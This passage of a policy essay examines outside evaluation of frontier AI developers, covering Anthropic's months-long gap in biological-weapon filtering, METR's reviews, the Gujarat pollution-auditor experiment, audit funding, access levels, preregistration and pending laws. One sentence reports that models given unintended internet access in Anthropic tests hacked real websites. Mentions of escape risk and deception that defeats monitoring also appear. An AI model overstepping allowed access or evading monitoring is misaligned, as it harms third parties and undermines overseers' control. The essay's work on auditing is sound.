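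Anthropic had missed the gap in its earlier assessment and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though ai.rud.is notes that the new rating was still no higher than "low". Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the general public, so most of these chats were probably harmless. But dangerous requests are very rare in any case. If one in ten million of the 133 million chats had been a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, there would have been about 13 such attempts, and the filters were one of the main ways to find them.

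Self-reporting worked here in the sense that Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing mistake that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and would not have expected Anthropic to reveal them all. METR's reviews were unlikely to catch this mistake because they covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, not biological misuse.

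Still, the earlier rating had been too favourable for months, and outsiders had no way of knowing. Anthropic's claim that a safeguard was in place had the same weakness as a low count of customer complaints about gunshot alerts, since nobody was checking whether a lack of reported problems meant there were none. Mowshowitz gives a second example, from an Anthropic test in which models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and, in three cases, hacked real websites. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

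A regular check would have been simple in principle. Someone could send a few harmless test requests through every route people use to reach the models and confirm that the filters react. An outside reviewer could do this without seeing any secret research, so a claim that the filters cover every route is easier to verify than one about the pace of progress.

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

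In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

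Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's most senior executives, said in an interview published on 29 November that a major factor in the lab's recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If progress was getting harder, researchers working in the old way might now manage only 70% of their former pace. AI could then be a major factor by supplying the other 30%, while the index kept rising at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of gains made after the October report. A less charitable explanation is that the company had reason to give a low figure when discussing risk and a high one in an interview about new products. A reviewer with access to the index, the scores of unreleased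 models and the staff could probably tell which explanation is right, but no such review of Google DeepMind has been published.

Google has allowed other kinds of outside testing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which the auditing organisation AVERI tested Gemini with questions Google never saw. AVERI had no access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from preparing for them. But AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method works and did not learn how safe the model is.

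METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies where it has piloted risk assessments. All except Amazon took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape their control. The report covered this shared risk and did not test each company's own published case. METR has not published an investigation of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Amazon comparable to its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not on METR's list.

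Anthropic has the longest public record of errors in its risk reports partly because it let an outside reviewer look for them. The miscounted survey answer and the 1.97 figure are known because METR saw the underlying material, and similar mistakes at a company without such a review would probably have stayed private. Judging developers' reliability by the number of published criticisms would therefore favor those that have been examined least.

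## Rules and institutions for third-party evaluation

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is probably the best evidence on how to get honest reports from outside evaluators. It did not involve AI, but the auditors had the same conflict of interest as anyone an AI developer hires to check its claims.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm could not keep the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

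Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably reported some measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years and made four changes:

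- The researchers picked the auditor for each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and accounting for differences between auditors did not change the result. The drop therefore did not happen simply because the new system attracted more honest people.

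The plants in the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants had cut back the most. They also had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. Repeat measurements do little if plants can keep hiring the most lenient auditor, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

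Pollution is also easier to check than most AI safety claims, because a second team can return ten days later with the same instruments. Nobody can repeat a measurement of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But many safety claims rest on tests, and a second team can repeat a sample of those. If it rechecks a random fifth of the results, an evaluator who has falsified ten of them has a high chance of having at least one rechecked:

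1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Even Gujarat had something like evaluation awareness. Plants knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day.

### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Frontier AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as the plants did. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of outside audits for these companies. They say that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may soften a report in the hope of being hired again. They list other possible payers, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry, but don't recommend one. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in demand for audits.)

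Anthropic has tried two funding arrangements for third-party evaluation. METR took no payment for its autumn investigation and relies on other funders. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better.

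Other industries often treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Accenture as a whole is large enough to stay below that limit, but Faculty, the AI business that leads the work, might not be. Brundage and colleagues also want firms to keep auditing separate from consulting. That is harder for Accenture, which helps businesses and governments adopt AI and so has some reason to want AI to look safe.

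A levy would copy Gujarat's central fund, but the developer would also have to give up the choice of evaluator. A government could instead do the evaluations itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers. But governments can also have a stake in the result, as the Home Office did with its burglary projects.

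A company could also give the choice of evaluator to a body separate from its management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, is an obvious candidate. A trust with the power to require a review would protect the public only if it could also pick the reviewer, pay for the work and publish the result over management's objections.

### Who chooses the measure

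The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the view of the developers who make up the forum. It describes three roles for outsiders: checking the developer's own tests, running tests of their own design, and supplying skills the developer lacks. The third is useful, but the forum says it is less about evaluating safety claims, so a developer should not present it as independent evaluation.

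Checking the developer's tests can expose serious faults. A reviewer might find, for example, that a test meant to measure whether a model could help make a biological weapon instead measures general knowledge of microbiology. But a reviewer allowed to check only the calculation would have approved New York's contract formula for ShotSpotter, which credited the company for every alert. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own metrics and to widen the investigation if they find something unexpected.

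Brundage and colleagues disagree with the forum about who counts as an outsider. The forum says staff who are sufficiently independent of the testing teams can also do open-ended assessments. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams too dependent on the company to give the public credible assurance. They are right, since a developer's employees usually have careers and often shares at stake. Internal teams may still find problems that outsiders miss, though.

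An evaluation's scope matters as much as its method. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one product but wrong about the company. A developer may have internal models with broader permissions than the public version, or special versions for large customers. For example, an auditor who tested Anthropic's biological weapons filters only in the public app could have found them working while contractors' chats went unfiltered.

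### How much access evaluators get

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which tell readers how much an audit could have found:

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; models the company didn't mention |
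| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, incident records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Years; full access to all models, the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

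They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They acknowledge that the cost figures are very uncertain.

The table is most useful for interpreting favorable audit results. "We found no evidence of danger" means little at level 1, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first level 1 audits. METR's eleven-week investigation in autumn 2026 matched level 2 in length and interviews, but METR did not test the unreleased models itself, so the investigation probably falls between the two levels.

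Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

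The Frontier Model Forum says evaluators should receive "only the minimum information necessary". That is sensible for a model's weights, which an attacker could steal and use without safeguards. But if the developer decides what is necessary, evaluators cannot look for problems that the developer hasn't thought of. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over access to an independent mediator. If a company still refused access without a good reason, auditors would assume the worst about whatever it withheld, as financial auditors sometimes do.

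### Who may publish and redact

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the October arrangement. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. These terms are better than those for METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment evidence, which the company could have blocked entirely. Still, METR's report on the speed of AI research showed that an independent conclusion is hard to assess when the company removes most of the evidence for it.

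Letting the evaluator judge the redactions is a partial remedy. For its March 2026 review, METR read the unredacted risk report and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. This gives readers an outside opinion on whether the company hid anything for a bad reason, although the company still makes the final decision on what to redact.

Brundage and colleagues would remove that final say by sending disagreements to arbitration. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it was fair. This is closer to Gujarat's system, where the regulator received every audit report and could act on it even though the public did not see the measurements.

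Other disclosures would reveal no secrets. Developers' safety reports sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard under which evaluators disclose who they are, what they examined, what access they lacked and what limits they accepted on publication. Readers will give a favourable review less weight if they know the company could have blocked its publication.

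### Whether the pass mark comes first

A developer that sets its pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always pass. Suppose it can choose among five ways of scoring a test, each of which has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one method clears the model is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which evaluators record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Medical researchers already do this for clinical trials. An AI evaluator can leave the plan with a third party until the tests are over, so the developer cannot train the model on the questions.

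Strict preregistration conflicts with evaluators' freedom to follow up on surprises, which is often how they find the worst problems. Scientists usually resolve this by running both planned and unplanned tests and labeling which results came from which. Evaluators can use planned tests to confirm a safety claim and unplanned tests to cast doubt on it, but they should not use an unplanned test to defend a claim that has already failed.

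Before auditors' pay depended on accuracy, the Gujarat researchers applied the scoring formula to the previous year's readings and showed each auditor the result. After that, nobody could complain that the measure was a surprise or change it to suit a disappointing score.

As Brundage and colleagues argue, every conclusion should also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes. Developers update their products so often that a favourable report could otherwise be treated as valid after the system it describes has changed.

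### What happens after a failure

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator was willing to punish plants. Its files on the plants in the study show 8,627 inspections, followed by 4,269 actions ranging from warning letters to orders to cut off a plant's electricity. Without that threat, plants might have ignored even accurate reports.

An AI developer whose system fails an outside evaluation usually decides for itself what to do next. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed American framework that would change this less than it seems to. Developers would have to submit models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release, but CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, for instance because it was understaffed, the developer could release the model anyway.

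Removing the deadline would let officials delay a model indefinitely without having to justify it. A compromise would be to start counting the time only when the developer has given the evaluators everything they need, so that developers would have no reason to stall.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or public release of frontier models. He would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Power over internal use matters because an AI that speeds up research could cause harm before its release.

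Evaluators can also fail. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, which could inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat some of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

### Laws, codes and pledges in late 2026

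California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is mainly a transparency law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) applies its title phrase to the law because developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can check their claims. As passed, the law requires large developers to say how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law take a similar approach.

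By June 2026, Amodei, who had supported all three laws, was arguing that transparency was no longer enough and that frontier models should undergo technical testing, as aircraft do. A policy framework from Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to use external evaluators and disclose the results. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the tests would cover risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

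The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than SB 53 by requiring developers that sign it to obtain independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. Signatories are excused from this requirement if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. That exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more of them.

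Two recent pledges are weaker. Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could keep either promise by hiring an evaluator of its choice for a narrow task.

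Amodei's latest proposals, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would make outside evaluation compulsory. As Stanton describes them, government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model. Every frontier developer would also have to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.

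These are still only proposals, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

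### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Every evaluator with deep access is another person who could leak or lose a developer's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it might be a more attractive target now that its staff work inside Anthropic.

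The usual answer to concerns about secrecy is to bring the evaluators to the data. They can work in the developer's offices on its computers, and different evaluators can see different parts. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers in this way. Evaluators also need to keep their tests from the developer, which could otherwise prepare for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that hides each side's material from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

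Brundage and colleagues estimate that at the start of 2026, only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum also says that few experts understand both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity.

The shortage is serious but may be manageable if the rules cover only a handful of companies. METR's autumn investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half people for eleven weeks, or 27.5 working weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five developers would take

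5 × 4 × 27.5 = 550 working weeks a year,

or about 12 full-time people. Covering four areas of risk in similar depth would take about 50. The harder problem is finding the right 50, because somebody who can judge the pace of AI research may know nothing about viruses. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting lead auditors hire specialists for part of an audit.

A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, which a frontier developer could afford even several times a year. Cheap audits should cause more concern. In Gujarat, the fee that paid for honest work was nearly twice the usual price, which was low partly because auditors skipped the measurements.

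Evaluators may be captured, meaning that they come to see things as the developer does, especially if they share its offices and hope to work there one day. People already move between these jobs. By the time Singer and colleagues published their report on SB 53, one of the report's writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers OpenAI, and another writer California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't show that the report is biased, but they show how small the field is.

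Cooling-off periods would help, but they remove people from a field that already has too few. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company. Randomly assigning evaluators to companies would probably help more than either rule, because an evaluator gains little by pleasing a company that cannot choose to rehire it.

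Audit requirements can favour large firms, since a $1 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million. To avoid this, SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply many of their duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the cost of compliance.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a small, well-funded company could build a powerful model before it had many customers. A threshold based on the model's abilities would match the risk better, but a small company that crossed it would need help paying for the evaluation. An industry levy proportional to revenue could fund that help.

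A related complaint is that the largest developers are writing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Amodei agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Licensed testers and a government veto would not be self-regulation, but their independence will depend on the details of the rules, and a company with Anthropic's money and expertise will have a lot of influence over those.

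### A template for one safety claim

"Our models have strong safeguards against biological misuse" is too vague for anyone to check. A narrower claim is that the safeguards are switched on everywhere, which Anthropic wrongly believed for eleven months. An imaginary developer could report it like this:

| Item | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Claim | From January to March 2027, our biological weapons filter checked conversations with Model A on every route people could use to reach it |
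| Routes | Public app, developer interface, contractors' tools, staff tools |
| Not covered | Whether the filter recognises dangerous requests; our other models |
| Measures | Share of all conversations that have no filter record; share of test requests that the filter blocks on each route |
| Evidence | Conversation counts from the servers, kept by a team that doesn't run the filter; 300 harmless requests per route, each containing a phrase the filter should block, which the evaluator sends at random times |
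| Pass mark, fixed in December 2026 | No more than one conversation in 10,000 without a filter record, and every test request blocked |
| Evaluator | Its name, who chose it, who pays it and what other business it does with us |
| Access | Server and filter logs, accounts on all four routes, interviews with engineers, and a list of anything we refused |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes the result without our approval; we may redact only the test phrases; the regulator gets the full report |
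| Expiry | When we add a route or change the filter, and in any case after six months |
| If we fail | We close the affected route until the filter works, search the unfiltered conversations for dangerous requests, and tell the regulator within three days |

The two measures catch different faults. If the filter blocks all 300 requests on a route, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it was missing for less than about 1% of the quarter. A complete outage lasting one day out of 90 would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one request:

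1 − (89/90)³⁰⁰ = 0.96

Unlike the requests, the server counts can reveal a route that the developer forgot to list. A gap like Anthropic's, at about 400,000 conversations a day, would leave 36 million without a filter record in a quarter. If the developer had 10 billion conversations in that quarter, the pass mark would allow only one million without a record.

Before the quarter starts, the evaluator should switch the filter off for one test account and confirm that both measures detect the change. Otherwise, a perfect result might only mean the check was broken.

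A developer could pass this evaluation with a filter that misses most dangerous requests, because the test phrases are deliberately easy to spot. Testing the filter's recall, the share of dangerous requests it catches, would require a separate claim and a set of realistic requests written by biosecurity specialists and kept secret from the developer until the test.
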